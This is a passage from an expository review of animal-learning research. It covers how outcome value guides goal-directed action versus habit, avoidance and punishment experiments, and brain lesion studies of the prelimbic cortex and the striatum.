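They argue that two systems control behaviour. One consists of reflexes and habits, and the state of the body affects it directly. A rat licks when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, but a rat that lacks sodium licks instead of gaping the first time it tastes strong salt. The other system controls goal-directed actions and has no direct access to the body's needs, so it must get the values of its goals another way.

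Dickinson and Balleine propose that a goal gets its value from conscious feeling. When the rat tastes the sugar again, it feels disgust at the same time, and this experience lowers the sugar's value as a goal. They call this hedonic interface theory, because pleasure and disgust connect the two systems. Afterward, the rat can act on the new value without feeling anything.

The theory predicts that a drug that reduces nausea should matter while the rat is learning the sugar's new value, but not while it is deciding whether to press the lever. Balleine and his colleagues tested this in 1995 with ondansetron. Rats that received the drug before they tasted the sugar again pressed the lever more in a later test than rats that had tasted the sugar without it. Giving the drug at the time of the test made no difference.

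The second result counts against the neurologist Antonio Damasio's theory, at least for this task. He proposed that considering each option gives people bodily feelings that guide their choice. If the rats had avoided the lever because the thought of sugar made them feel sick, ondansetron should have increased their pressing during the test.

Pleasure appears to work in the same way. The drug midazolam makes rats lick more at pleasant tastes. In a 1994 experiment, rats that had eaten a food under midazolam later pressed a lever for it more in extinction (when pressing no longer produced food) than rats that had not eaten it under the drug.

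The salt experiment raises a difficulty for this theory. More than 80% of Robinson and Berridge's rats licked or stuck out their tongues when the salt lever appeared, before they had tasted salt while lacking sodium. If a cue can produce pleasure in advance, it might raise the value of salt before the rat tastes it again. Dickinson and Balleine allow for this possibility. One could test it by showing the salt lever to rats that lack sodium, then letting them perform a separate action that used to produce salt. If they performed it more than rats that had not seen the lever, the anticipated pleasure would have raised the value of salt without another taste.

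### Does the value have to be felt?

The drug experiments show that a rat's reaction to food helps set the food's value, but they do not show that the rat feels the reaction. Ondansetron could have the same effect on pressing by reducing an unconscious signal of sickness. Berridge uses "liking" for reactions to pleasant things, conscious or not, and his usage fits these results as well as an explanation based on conscious feeling does.

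Dickinson and Balleine accept that evolution could have managed without feeling. A factory sensor can turn the pressure in a tank into a number for a computer without anything feeling the pressure. They claim that evolution happened to use conscious experience for the corresponding job in animals. This is a claim about how brains work, and it does not follow from the fact that something has to do the job.

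Evidence from people also suggests that consciousness may matter less than the theory implies. In 2005 Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger reported that pictures of happy and angry faces affected how much people drank and how they valued a drink, even though other images masked the faces so that people did not consciously see them. This shows that an unconscious reaction can influence value. But people consciously tasted the drink, and the experiment did not test whether a new value would carry over to an action learned earlier.

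Moors also gives consciousness a smaller role. She holds that the beliefs, desires and intentions behind goal-directed behaviour are unconscious by default. They can take the form of words or images, and the process that weighs them can be fast and effortless. Her view only partly conflicts with Dickinson and Balleine's, since they also think a value can guide action unconsciously once the animal has learned it.

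The remaining disagreement is about how an outcome acquires its value. According to Moors, people can come to represent what an action leads to, and how good that is, through instruction, observation and inference, among other ways. Someone who hears that the sandwiches in the fridge are contaminated can decide not to fetch one without first tasting it and feeling sick. Dickinson and Balleine do not deny this, because their theory allows values to come from sources other than pleasure and disgust. But it means that, at least in people, some changes in value do not require feeling.

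### Consciousness as thinking about one's thoughts

Rolls separates consciousness from goal-directed action more sharply in his higher-order syntactic thought theory. Higher-order thought theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it. In Rolls's version, these thoughts have a syntax, a structure that specifies how their parts are related, as in a sentence, but they don't have to be in a spoken language.

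Rolls argues that thoughts about one's own thoughts are useful for correcting plans. Suppose someone plans to borrow a ladder, climb onto the roof and clear a gutter, but water still runs down the wall afterwards. The person cannot tell from this result alone which step was wrong. A system that can examine its own earlier thoughts can go back through the plan and find the mistaken assumption. Rolls suggests that it feels like something to be a system that thinks about its own thoughts in this way, and that emotions become conscious feelings when they enter that system.

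On this view, the orbitofrontal cortex has a more limited role in feeling than in setting goals. Rolls describes the region as "at least on the route" to conscious emotion. In people, it connects to language areas, and he thinks these connections allow them to report how they feel. The region could still calculate a food's value without conscious emotion or the ability to report it.

If Dickinson and Balleine are right, a rat that tastes the sugar, finds it disgusting and later presses the lever less has had a conscious experience. But on Rolls's theory, the rat could do all of this without feeling anything, unless it can also think about its own thoughts. Both theories predict the same behaviour in the devaluation test.

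Dickinson and Balleine have yet to show that the signal they describe must be conscious. Rolls's theory makes it hard to explain how a newborn baby could feel pain, since a baby is unlikely to be checking the steps of a plan. One could accept his explanation of why thinking about thoughts is useful and still doubt that all feeling depends on it.

### Devaluation as evidence of sentience

In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin defines sentience as the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. He separates the question of whether something is conscious from that of what makes an experience good or bad. On the second question, he starts from the idea that such an experience represents something as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided.

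*Negative valence, felt unpleasantness, and animal welfare* (2021) similarly separates the question of which species are conscious from the question of which of an animal's behaviours come from states that would be unpleasant if those states were conscious. A worm that wriggles away from a hook could be responding by reflex, whether or not worms are conscious.

Devaluation helps mainly with the second problem. A rat that stops pressing for sugar after illness has changed how it evaluates the sugar, but the test does not show that the evaluation is conscious.

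It is easy to imagine an unconscious system that shows both incentive learning and sensitivity to devaluation. Suppose a program stores the fact that pressing produces sugar and a number for the sugar's value, and changes that number only when a taste sensor detects the sugar. If something makes the sensor's reading negative, the program will keep pressing until it next samples the sugar, then stop. Some artificial agents already adjust their choices when the value of an outcome changes.

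Butlin has nevertheless argued that Dickinson and Balleine's experiments provide particularly good evidence of conscious feeling in rats. Part of his reason is that after a single illness, the rat's body is ready to reject the sugar, but the rat still acts as if the sugar were good until it tastes it again. Dickinson's own aversion became conscious when he tasted the food again. This similarity makes it more plausible that the rat feels something too, though the argument still assumes that the same process is conscious in both species.

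An animal's failure on the test is even weaker evidence about whether it is sentient. After long practice, a rat may keep pressing a lever for a food that it now rejects with signs of disgust. Its pressing has become a habit, but nothing suggests that the rat has stopped reacting to the taste. Likewise, an animal that learned only habits might still feel pain when injured.

Researchers face similar problems with other behavioural signs. In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain*, Brown and Birch discuss experiments in which an animal must decide how much of something unpleasant to tolerate for a reward. Such trade-offs appear on several lists of markers for pain or sentience, but critics have questioned what they show. Brown and Birch propose using these criticisms to improve the marker step by step.

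Devaluation experiments could be improved in the same way. A useful experiment with fish or bees would first train them to perform two actions that earn different foods. The experimenters would then pair one food with illness once, and let only some of the animals taste it again before a test without food. If only those animals cut back on the action that had earned it, their reaction to the taste would probably have changed the food's value as a goal. Watching whether they avoided a colour or smell associated with the food would not be enough, because the salt experiment shows that a cue can become more or less attractive without a second taste.

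Giving the animals a drug that blocks the reaction during the second taste would make the result more informative. The experimenters would first have to find a drug that works in the species they are testing, because one that relieves nausea in rats may have no effect on bees.

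## Working to avoid a shock

In the earlier examples, rats pressed a lever for something they could taste. Rats can also learn to press a lever to prevent an electric shock. Pain is punishing without any learning, so these rats have a clear reason to press, but nothing happens when a press succeeds.

*Safety out of control* explains why avoidance learning troubled early learning theorists. Under Thorndike's law, something satisfying must closely follow a lever press to strengthen it. But an animal spends nearly all its life not being shocked, so it is hard to see how the absence of a shock could strengthen one particular response. The goal explanation has a different problem, because the rat would have to act because of a shock that it expects but never experiences if it succeeds.

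### Fear and relief

The American psychologist O. H. Mowrer proposed the best-known answer in 1947. In a typical experiment, a tone sounds a few seconds before a shock, and the rat can prevent the shock by running to the other side of a box. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes the two steps of Mowrer's two-factor theory:

1. The tone precedes shock, so the rat comes to fear the tone. This is Pavlovian conditioning.
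2. When the rat runs, its fear falls, and this relief strengthens running.

On this theory, a successful response does have a consequence, a drop in fear. The second step applies Thorndike's law of effect, with relief as the satisfaction. The rat doesn't need to know that running prevents the shock, so its running could be a habit.

Animals learn to avoid shock most efficiently when the response both ends the warning signal and prevents the shock. This finding fits Mowrer's theory but does not show which effect matters, since the two occur together.

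### Dogs that kept jumping

In the early 1950s, Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne trained dogs in a box with two compartments separated by a barrier. A warning signal came on, and a severe shock followed unless the dog jumped the barrier in time. The dogs soon learned to jump before the shock. When the experimenters switched the shock off, the dogs went on jumping at the signal, in some cases for hundreds of trials.

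*Avoidance learning* points out that the dogs' fear should have extinguished (faded), because the signal was no longer followed by a shock. Without fear, there would be no relief to strengthen jumping, so the dogs should have stopped. They did come to look calmer, but they kept jumping.

Solomon and Wynne replied that a practised dog jumps so quickly that it hardly experiences the signal, so its fear has little chance to extinguish. They called this anxiety conservation. They also suggested that the fear left by a very painful shock may never disappear completely. In other experiments, dogs' hearts still reacted to a signal for shock months or even years after the last shock, which gives this idea some support and means that a dog that looks calm may still be afraid.

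But anxiety conservation creates another problem. If the dog jumps before it has time to become afraid, it gets little relief from jumping, and according to the theory, relief is what keeps the response going.

### Expecting no shock

Martin Seligman and James Johnston offered a different explanation in 1973. They proposed that the dog prefers no shock to shock and has learned two things:

- If it jumps, no shock will come.
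- If it does not jump, a shock will come.

These expectations and the preference are enough to produce the jump. The theory keeps Mowrer's conditioned fear to explain the emotional reactions, but a trained dog no longer needs fear or relief to jump.

The dog's two expectations, that jumping prevents the shock and that staying brings it, explain well why it keeps jumping after the shock is turned off. Each jump is followed by no shock, which confirms the first expectation. The second is now false, but the dog never stays long enough to find out. A rat pressing a lever for pellets can discover a change much more easily, because it gets no pellet as soon as the dispenser stops working. A dog with a goal and no evidence against its beliefs would therefore keep jumping, even though this may look like a mindless habit.

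The theory also predicts that a dog should stop jumping if it has to stay and discovers that no shock comes. Solomon and his colleagues blocked the jump with a sheet of glass, which could extinguish the response. But the glass also exposed the dog to the signal for longer, which should reduce its fear, so Mowrer's theory predicts the same result.

### Experiencing the shock under morphine

Devaluation can distinguish between the theories. If the rat presses because it wants to avoid the shock, making the shock less unpleasant should reduce its pressing. Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues (2014) report results from this test in their own laboratory in *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*.

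The rats had no warning signal. On the final schedule, a shock-free period averaging two minutes ended in a few brief shocks to the feet, unless the rat pressed the lever first. A press cancelled the shocks and produced five seconds of sound, after which a new shock-free period began. The test had three stages:

1. The rats learned to press the lever to avoid shock.
2. The experimenters took the lever away and gave the rats shocks that they could not prevent. One group received morphine, which relieves pain, before these sessions. The other group received morphine only before sessions without shocks.
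3. The lever returned, and the experimenters tested the rats without the drug and without any shocks.

The rats that had experienced the shock under morphine pressed less. Amphetamine, which can also relieve pain, had the same effect. So did an opioid delivered directly into the brain, either to the periaqueductal grey, which helps control pain, or to the shell of the nucleus accumbens.

Both groups had received the drug and the shocks, so neither alone can explain the difference. The rats also could not have learned anything new about pressing, because the second stage had no lever. Their pressing seems to have depended on how bad the shock had felt when they last received it. The morphine had worn off by the time of the test, so a shock would have hurt as much as ever. The rats were using a value they had learned in another state, like the rats that pressed more for a food they had eaten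 under midazolam.

The result is good evidence that avoidance can be goal-directed, but it does not exclude Mowrer's theory. When shocks become less painful, the chamber where they occur also becomes less frightening. In another experiment, Fernando and colleagues found that rats pressed less when the average shock-free period was longer, which they attribute to weaker fear of the chamber. Morphine could have reduced pressing in the same way, even if the rats used no knowledge of what the lever did. The researchers claim only that the shock may work through a representation of "at least some aspects of the avoidance contingency".

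Colwill and Rescorla dealt with a similar problem by giving each rat two actions and two foods. An equivalent experiment here would use one lever that prevents a shock and another that prevents something else unpleasant, such as a loud noise. If rats experienced only the shock under morphine and then reduced mainly their pressing of the lever that prevents shock, a general loss of fear could not explain the result.

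### The sound that means safety

The five seconds of sound after each press are relevant to a version of two-factor theory that the Polish scientist Jerzy Konorski based on experiments from the 1930s. Shock never follows the sound, so the sound becomes a safety signal that reduces fear, and the rat might press partly to hear it.

Fernando and colleagues gave seven rats a choice between two levers that prevented shock equally well, but only one also produced a sound. The rats tended to prefer that lever, and when the experimenters moved the sound to the other lever, their preference moved with it. This preference was statistically reliable in only two of the three phases. The rats also preferred the lever with the sound in a later session without shocks.

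This result fits more naturally with Konorski's idea that safety signals are rewarding than with Seligman and Johnston's theory. Their theory does not obviously predict it, since both levers prevented the shock, though one could argue that the sound made the rats more certain that a press had worked.

Fernando and colleagues then asked whether the sound was a goal. They played it to rats under morphine, without the lever, to make it more valuable. When these rats could press again, they pressed more than a control group, as long as pressing produced the sound. In another experiment, with 14 rats, pressing produced no sound for the first ten minutes of the test, and the two groups pressed at similar rates. Once the sound returned, the rats that had heard it under morphine pressed more.

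The sound had therefore gained value, but this did not affect pressing until the sound again followed a press. In this respect the rats behaved like habit learners, in that the sound strengthened pressing but they did not press in order to get it. The authors suggest that long training may be responsible, because their rats had practised for about a month. With so few rats, a small effect in the first ten minutes could also have gone undetected.

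Taken at face value, the two results mean that the same lever press can be goal-directed with respect to one outcome and habitual with respect to another. Pressing changed when the shock became less bad, but not when the sound became better. Calling the press "a habit" would leave out which outcome the experimenter tested.

### Continuing in spite of punishment

In avoidance, an animal has to act to prevent a punisher, whereas in punishment its own action brings the punisher and it has to hold back. If a lever that delivers pellets sometimes also delivers a shock, most rats press it less, by an amount that depends on the shock. Solomon (1964) describes the effects in rats, cats and dogs as the current rises from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes. A very weak shock may serve only as a signal. A stronger shock suppresses a rewarded response for a while, a still stronger one suppresses it partly but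 lastingly, and the strongest suppresses it completely.

Some animals and people continue even when the punishment is strong enough to stop others. A simple calculation helps to show why. The value of a press is:

(chance of pellet × value of pellet) − (chance of shock × badness of shock)

In an invented example, a press has a 0.1 chance of producing a pellet worth 10 and a 0.05 chance of producing a shock with a badness of 30:

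(0.1 × 10) − (0.05 × 30) = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5

A rat that knows all this should stop. There are at least three reasons why it might not:

- It does not mind the shock enough. If the badness is only 10, the result is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and pressing is worthwhile. Wanting the pellet more than other rats do has the same effect.
- It does not know which action causes the shock. Suppose there are two levers, only one of which gives shocks, and the rat presses both equally often. If it blames them equally, it treats each as having a 0.025 chance of producing a shock. The result for each lever is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so it continues to press both.
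- It presses from habit, so the calculation has no influence.

Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, looked for the cause of punishment insensitivity in 48 rats. The rats first learned to press two levers for food. Then, while both levers still delivered food, presses on one sometimes also turned on a signal that ended in a shock, and presses on the other sometimes turned on a different, harmless signal.

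Some rats moved away from the punished lever, while others kept pressing it. Those that kept pressing were just as afraid of the signal for shock and no keener on the food. This counts against the explanation that they minded the shock less or wanted the food more. The researchers concluded that these rats had failed to learn which lever brought the shock. However, rats can't report what they know, and a rat that knew this but pressed from habit might behave much the same way.

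People can answer such questions. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021) turned the task into a computer game called "Planets and Pirates". Players clicked on two planets to earn points. Clicking on one could also bring a pirate ship that took points away, and clicking on the other could bring a harmless ship. At times players could use a shield to protect their points.

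The players fell into two fairly distinct groups: those who avoided the planet that brought the pirates, and an "insensitive" group who did not. The groups did not differ in how much they liked winning points or disliked losing them, and both rated the pirate ship as bad. The main difference was that the insensitive players had not worked out that their own clicks on that planet brought the pirates.

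If people fail to avoid a punishment because they don't know which action causes it, telling them should solve the problem. A 2023 follow-up, *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, tested this in three experiments with 404 people in total. Partway through the game, the researchers told the players which action led to the punishment.

| Group | Number of people | Before being told | After being told |
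|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 104 | Avoided the punished action | Already avoiding it |
| Unaware | 191 | Did not avoid it | Avoided it |
| Compulsive | 109 | Did not avoid it | Still did not avoid it |

Before any punishment, the three groups clicked at similar rates, about 47 times a minute. Once punishment began, the sensitive players clicked less on the punished planet and more on the safe one. The other two groups kept clicking on both at high rates. Alternating between two planets takes more effort than staying with one, and it earned them less, so laziness alone does not explain their behavior.

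Nearly two-thirds of the 300 people who did not learn from experience changed once they had the information, so for them the second reason was clearly the important one. These proportions depend on how the researchers sorted people into groups and on how often the game punished them. Rare punishment made more players compulsive, even when each loss was severe.

The compulsive players are harder to explain. They may not have believed what they were told, or they may have believed it but not acted on it. Habit is also possible, but a short game leaves little time for the kind of practice that Adams gave his rats. Making the points worthless and seeing whether these players kept clicking could test for habit. Repeating the experiment with a painful punisher would also be useful, because losing points in a game is only mildly unpleasant.

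### How far punishers work like rewards

The shock experiment broadly supports Rolls's view that punishers, like rewards, set goals for action, because the rats worked less to avoid a shock after it had become less unpleasant. Drugs that block dopamine also interfere with learning to avoid punishers, so this avoidance may use some of the same brain processes as obtaining a reward.

One theory that Fernando and colleagues discuss is that the brain has an appetitive system for good things and an aversive system for bad ones, and that each inhibits the other. In this theory, a safety signal inhibits the aversive system, which frees the appetitive system and makes the signal rewarding. This should work only if the animal is already afraid. In an earlier study, rats learned a new response with a signal for sugar pellets but not with a safety signal. They may not have been frightened enough in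 that test for the safety signal to be rewarding.

Punishers also seem to limit an animal's choice of action more than rewards do. In 1970 Robert Bolles argued that a frightened animal falls back on its species' natural defences, such as freezing or fleeing. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, his theory holds that animals learn to avoid quickly if the required response resembles a natural defence, and otherwise depend more on feedback, such as a sound after each successful response. Rats easily learn to run from a tone, but pressing a lever is unlike anything they would do to escape a predator. Food also produces fixed responses that interfere with training, as happened with the Brelands' pigs, but rats learn to press levers for food fairly easily.

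An animal that works to avoid shock also has fewer chances to correct the value of its goal than one that works for food. A rat that works for pellets tastes one after each success, so it soon discovers if they have become less pleasant. If incentive learning applies to pain as it does to food, a rat that avoids every shock would have to fail, or receive a shock it could not prevent, to learn that the shock had become milder. People can learn this from someone else, but after long practice some keep responding even when they know that the shock can no longer reach them.

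## Brain lesions that remove one kind of control and spare the other

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants may have forgotten what the lever produces, or it may still know but press out of habit. A devaluation test alone can't distinguish the two, so researchers have damaged or temporarily switched off small regions of rats' brains, then checked whether the rats still adjust to a change in the food's value.

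### The logic of a double dissociation

If rats with damage to one brain region press a lever normally but ignore devaluation, that region may support goal-directed action. Alternatively, acting on a food's current value may be harder than pressing a lever, in which case almost any brain damage would affect that ability first.

A double dissociation, in which damage to each of two regions impairs a different ability, helps to rule out the explanation that one ability is just more fragile. If it were, damage to either region should impair that ability first. *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task* reports a double dissociation between orbitofrontal and neighbouring damage in monkeys.

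Healthy rats with a habit keep working for a food after it has been devalued. Rats with damage to a region that supports habits should instead adjust to the food's lower value. This half of the pattern looks like an improvement, and general ill health or confusion is unlikely to make a rat better at acting on what a food is worth.

### One action trained briefly, another at length

Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2003. They studied two neighbouring areas on the inner surface of the rat's frontal lobes, the prelimbic cortex and, below it, the infralimbic cortex. They injected 22 rats with a neuron-killing toxin in one area or the other, and gave ten more rats similar surgery without the toxin. After examining the brains, they included ten rats with prelimbic damage and seven with infralimbic damage in the analysis.

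Each rat learned two actions in two chambers that looked different:

1. In one chamber, the rat pressed a lever for one food, such as pellets, in 15 half-hour sessions. The lever was on an interval schedule averaging 60 seconds, and the rat earned about 450 rewards.
2. Over the next few days, the rat continued with this lever and also learned to press a second lever in the other chamber for a different food, such as sugar solution. Both levers were now on ratio schedules, and each earned 50 more rewards.
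3. The rat ate as much as it wanted of one food for an hour. It then had 15 minutes with each lever, without any rewards.
4. Two days later, the rat took the same test after eating the other food.

By the end of training, the rats had earned about 500 rewards with one lever and 50 with the other. The lesions did not affect how often they pressed, but they did affect the devaluation test:

| Group | Number of rats | Presses per minute, brief training | Presses per minute, long training | Did devaluation reduce pressing after brief training? | Did it after long training? |
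|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 10 | 8.9 | 15.0 | Yes | No |
| Prelimbic damage | 10 | 6.9 | 15.3 | No | No |
| Infralimbic damage | 7 | 8.7 | 14.1 | Yes | Yes |

The press rates come from the last training sessions before the test. Healthy rats were goal-directed with one lever and habitual with the other. Prelimbic damage changed only the goal-directed pressing, and infralimbic damage changed only the habitual pressing.

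The rats with prelimbic damage kept pressing the lever even though they recognized that the food was worth less to them. They mostly refused to eat more of it, and they visited the food tray less often in the chamber where they used to earn it. Approaching the tray is probably a Pavlovian response, and neither lesion affected how tray visits changed with the food's value.

The lever with long training had spent 15 sessions on an interval schedule, whereas the other lever had only been on ratio schedules. Interval schedules can encourage habits by themselves, so the healthy rats' habit may not have come from practice alone. The difference in schedules does not undermine the comparison between lesions, because every group had the same training.

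The statistical evidence is also modest. The crucial test of whether the lesions' effects differed between brief and long training only just reached significance, and one group had only seven rats. Part of the infralimbic result also came from rats pressing unusually often for the food they still wanted. Killcross and Coutureau suggest that a large meal of any food weakens habits, much as a drop in Hull's drive would, but that the rats with infralimbic damage were still working for a particular food. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

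### What the prelimbic cortex contributes

*Coordination des actions et des habitudes*, a later thesis from Bordeaux, reports experiments that switched off the prelimbic cortex at different stages. The results suggest that rats need this region only temporarily, while they are learning a goal-directed action. They must therefore store the knowledge that pressing produces pellets at least partly elsewhere.

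*The role of the anterior, mediodorsal, and parafascicular thalamus in instrumental conditioning* describes a test of whether the prelimbic cortex has to communicate with the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The experimenters damaged the prelimbic cortex on one side and the thalamus on the other, and cut the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. This left one healthy copy of each region, but the two could no longer communicate. Control rats either had both lesions on the same side, which left a complete circuit on the other, or had sham surgery. All the rats learned to press at similar rates, but devaluation affected the disconnected rats differently from the controls, which suggests that the two regions have to work together.

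Rats with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes both areas, can still adapt to some changes in the consequences of their actions. In *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012) damaged this region and then changed what pressing did. The damaged rats learned to hold back when a press cancelled a reward. But when food arrived equally often whether or not they pressed, they did not reduce their pressing, although healthy rats did.

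This difference makes sense if a habit system was still working. When pressing cancels food, the food arrives only after other behaviour, so stimulus-response learning can strengthen whatever the rat does instead. When the food is free, some of it still arrives just after a press and could keep the habit going, so the rat needs to know that pressing makes no difference to stop.

Other tasks suggest that the labels "goal area" and "habit area" are too simple. In *Loss of Hierarchical Control by Occasion Setters*, Roughley and Killcross (2019) taught rats that one signal changed the meaning of another. For example, a stimulus that usually led to food did not do so when a second stimulus came with it. Rats with damage to either area could learn this, but they responded differently from healthy rats when the second stimulus appeared in new combinations. No action earned the food in this task.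 The prelimbic cortex may help rats use context to choose between things they have learned, and the infralimbic cortex may help them suppress inappropriate responses. The control of actions by goals or habits would then be one example of these more general functions.

People with damage to the lower inner part of the frontal lobes can have a similar problem. *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) comments on a study of six such patients, who had trouble adjusting their behaviour when a goal changed. The study compared them with healthy people and with patients with temporal lobe damage. This is evidence that the frontal lobes matter for goals in people too, but it does not show which human area corresponds to the prelimbic cortex.

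### Two parts of the striatum

Killcross and Coutureau thought the infralimbic cortex let habits take over from goal-directed actions. They doubted that it stored the habits, which they thought formed in the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia.

In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained rats to press a lever for sugar on interval schedules. Some rats had damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the outer part of the upper striatum, and others had sham surgery. The researchers then gave some rats in each group lithium chloride after sugar, and gave the rest a harmless injection. Lithium chloride produced a similar aversion to sugar in both groups. In the extinction test, sham-surgery rats with the aversion pressed as much as those without it. Among rats with dorsolateral damage, those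 with the aversion pressed less than those without it.

A second experiment added rats with damage to the inner, or dorsomedial, part of the striatum. These rats ignored devaluation, as did the rats with sham surgery. This shows that the dorsolateral result depends on where the striatum is damaged. The experiment cannot show what the dorsomedial part does, because interval training had already made healthy rats insensitive to devaluation, so the lesion could not reduce their sensitivity further.

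In 2005 Yin, Balleine and their colleagues reported the other half of the dissociation, using a task in which healthy rats remained goal-directed. Damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum, whether before or after training, made the rats insensitive both to devaluation and to whether their actions produced the food. Temporarily switching off the region had the same effect, as did blocking a receptor there that is important for learning. Unlike the prelimbic cortex, this part of the striatum therefore seems necessary for using knowledge of an outcome as well as for acquiring it.

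The front of the dorsomedial striatum may have a different function from the rear, which may also help animals learn which outcome a stimulus predicts. "Dorsomedial" and "dorsolateral" are convenient labels for regions that probably contain several circuits.

### A habit does not erase the goal

Killcross and Coutureau describe two ways a habit might take over. A practised rat might still know that pressing a lever produces pellets, with a stimulus-response link overriding this knowledge when the rat acts. Or the knowledge might fade as the rat presses more steadily, as in Perez and Dickinson's theory.

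The lesions favour the first possibility. Rats that were goal-directed throughout and rats that were habitual throughout learned to press equally quickly, so either system can evidently support learning from the start. Yin's rats with dorsolateral damage, which lacked a working habit system, learned to press for sugar and stopped when they no longer wanted it. Perez and Dickinson's simulations imply that such rats should have pressed very little, because simulated goal-directed strength stayed near zero on an interval schedule.

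This evidence is not decisive, because the surgery came before training. The lesions could have prevented habits from forming, or changed the rhythm of pressing in a way that made the effects of pressing easier to detect. To show that knowledge survives beneath a habit, the experimenter has to intervene after the habit has formed.

Damaging or switching off the dorsolateral striatum in rats that already have a habit makes their lever pressing sensitive to devaluation again. Switching off a region cannot teach a rat what the lever produces, so the rat must have known it already. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2006), in *Inactivation of dorsolateral striatum enhances sensitivity to changes in the action–outcome contingency*, used a different test, in which rats had to stop performing a previously rewarded action to earn a reward. Rats were more sensitive to the new rule with the dorsolateral striatum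 switched off. Rats also need an intact infralimbic cortex to express a habit they have already learned.

The two kinds of control can also alternate within a day. *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions* describes mice that learned to press a lever on a ratio schedule in one setting and on an interval schedule in another. After the food's value changed, healthy mice adjusted their pressing in the ratio setting but not in the interval setting. Mice with damage to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, adjusted in neither setting, although they ate normal amounts when fed before the test.

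These findings fit the idea that two processes learn at the same time and compete to control behavior. The Bordeaux thesis reports signs of this competition even early in training, before anyone would expect a strong habit. A rat that looks purely goal-directed after a few sessions may therefore already have a stimulus-response link that is too weak to control its behavior.

### Habits as sequences of actions

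On the competition account, the goal-directed and habit systems are alternatives at the same level, and something has to decide between them at each step. Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine (2013) call this arrangement flat in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*. They propose a hierarchy instead, in which a habit is a sequence of actions that practice has joined into a unit. A goal-directed process chooses the unit, and its actions then follow one another without further evaluation.

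A rat new to the lever might press it, notice the result, go to the tray and eat. With practice, pressing and going to the tray could become a single routine. The rat would still choose to start the routine because it leads to food, but would then carry it out without considering each movement separately. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* traces a similar idea to the American psychologist William James, who thought that people deliberate only occasionally, mainly to select and start habitual actions.

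Grouping movements into a single routine saves effort. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, give the example of plaiting hair. A plait takes many small movements, which a practised person can treat as one routine and repeat for each plait. Someone planning a hairstyle can then think about plaits without thinking about finger movements.

The account has to explain why a practised rat keeps performing its routine after the food has lost its value, since a rat that chose the routine by considering the food should stop. One possible answer is that the rat attaches a stored value to the whole routine and does not recalculate it from what the food is now worth. Mugan and colleagues include theories of this kind in their review. But a stored value that does not depend on the outcome's current worth is close to an ordinary habit, so this version of the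 account differs less from the rival habit account.

Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex or the rear dorsomedial striatum lose goal-directed control but keep pressing. This is another difficulty for the idea that a goal-directed process has to launch every routine, because these rats should then have nothing to start their pressing. Perhaps some other process can launch a familiar routine, but then a habit would not always need a goal-directed choice.

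Evidence from recordings is more favourable. *Investigating habits* describes rats running a T-shaped maze with a different reward at the end of each arm. Neurons in the dorsolateral striatum became most active around the beginning and end of a well-learned run, as if the run had become a unit. Because the rewards differed, the experimenters could devalue one and confirm that the rats were running by habit.

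However, learning a sequence and forming a habit may not depend on exactly the same regions. *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* reports that the two parts of the striatum affect sequence learning in opposite ways, and that rats with prelimbic or infralimbic damage learned a sequence of actions as well as healthy rats. Infralimbic damage prevents habits in lever-pressing, so if every habit is simply a sequence, it should have impaired sequence learning too. Dezfouli and Balleine could reply that this region affects when a rat uses a sequence and has no role in building one.

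Dezfouli and Balleine tested the two accounts more directly, using a task in which people made two choices in a row. Suppose that choosing left usually leads to a blue screen, where choosing right is best. With practice, people could learn "left, then right" as a single sequence. Occasionally, choosing left leads instead to a green screen, where right is a poor choice. Someone carrying out the sequence should still tend to choose right, and quickly. If the two choices were separate habits, the green screen should trigger its own response. The choices and reaction times supported the sequence account.

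Bursts of lever-pressing also provide a test of the sequence account. If a goal-directed choice starts each burst and the rest runs automatically, devaluation should mainly make bursts less frequent. In Reed's experiments with people, mentioned earlier, devaluation instead affected responses within a burst more than the first one. This is some evidence against the sequence account, although the account may not have been meant to cover bursts of identical responses.

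Mugan and colleagues suggest recording brain activity at the moment of choice, because planning and habit can produce nearly identical behaviour once actions have become routines. The activity should represent the goal ahead if the animal is planning which routine to use, but only the current situation if it starts the routine from habit. Combining these recordings with devaluation would show whether the activity stops representing the goal when the animal stops responding to the goal's value.

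### Dopamine and repeated actions

Neither account yet explains how practice builds a stimulus-response link, but the usual explanation involves dopamine. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reviews evidence that dopamine neurons respond to a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. An unexpected food pellet triggers dopamine release in the striatum, which strengthens connections that were active just before. This resembles Thorndike's view that satisfaction strengthens a bond without becoming part of it.

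Dopamine seems to be necessary for habits. Faure, Haberland and colleagues (2005) found that damaging the pathway that supplies the upper striatum with dopamine disrupted habit formation (*Lesion to the Nigrostriatal Dopamine System Disrupts Stimulus-Response Habit Formation*).

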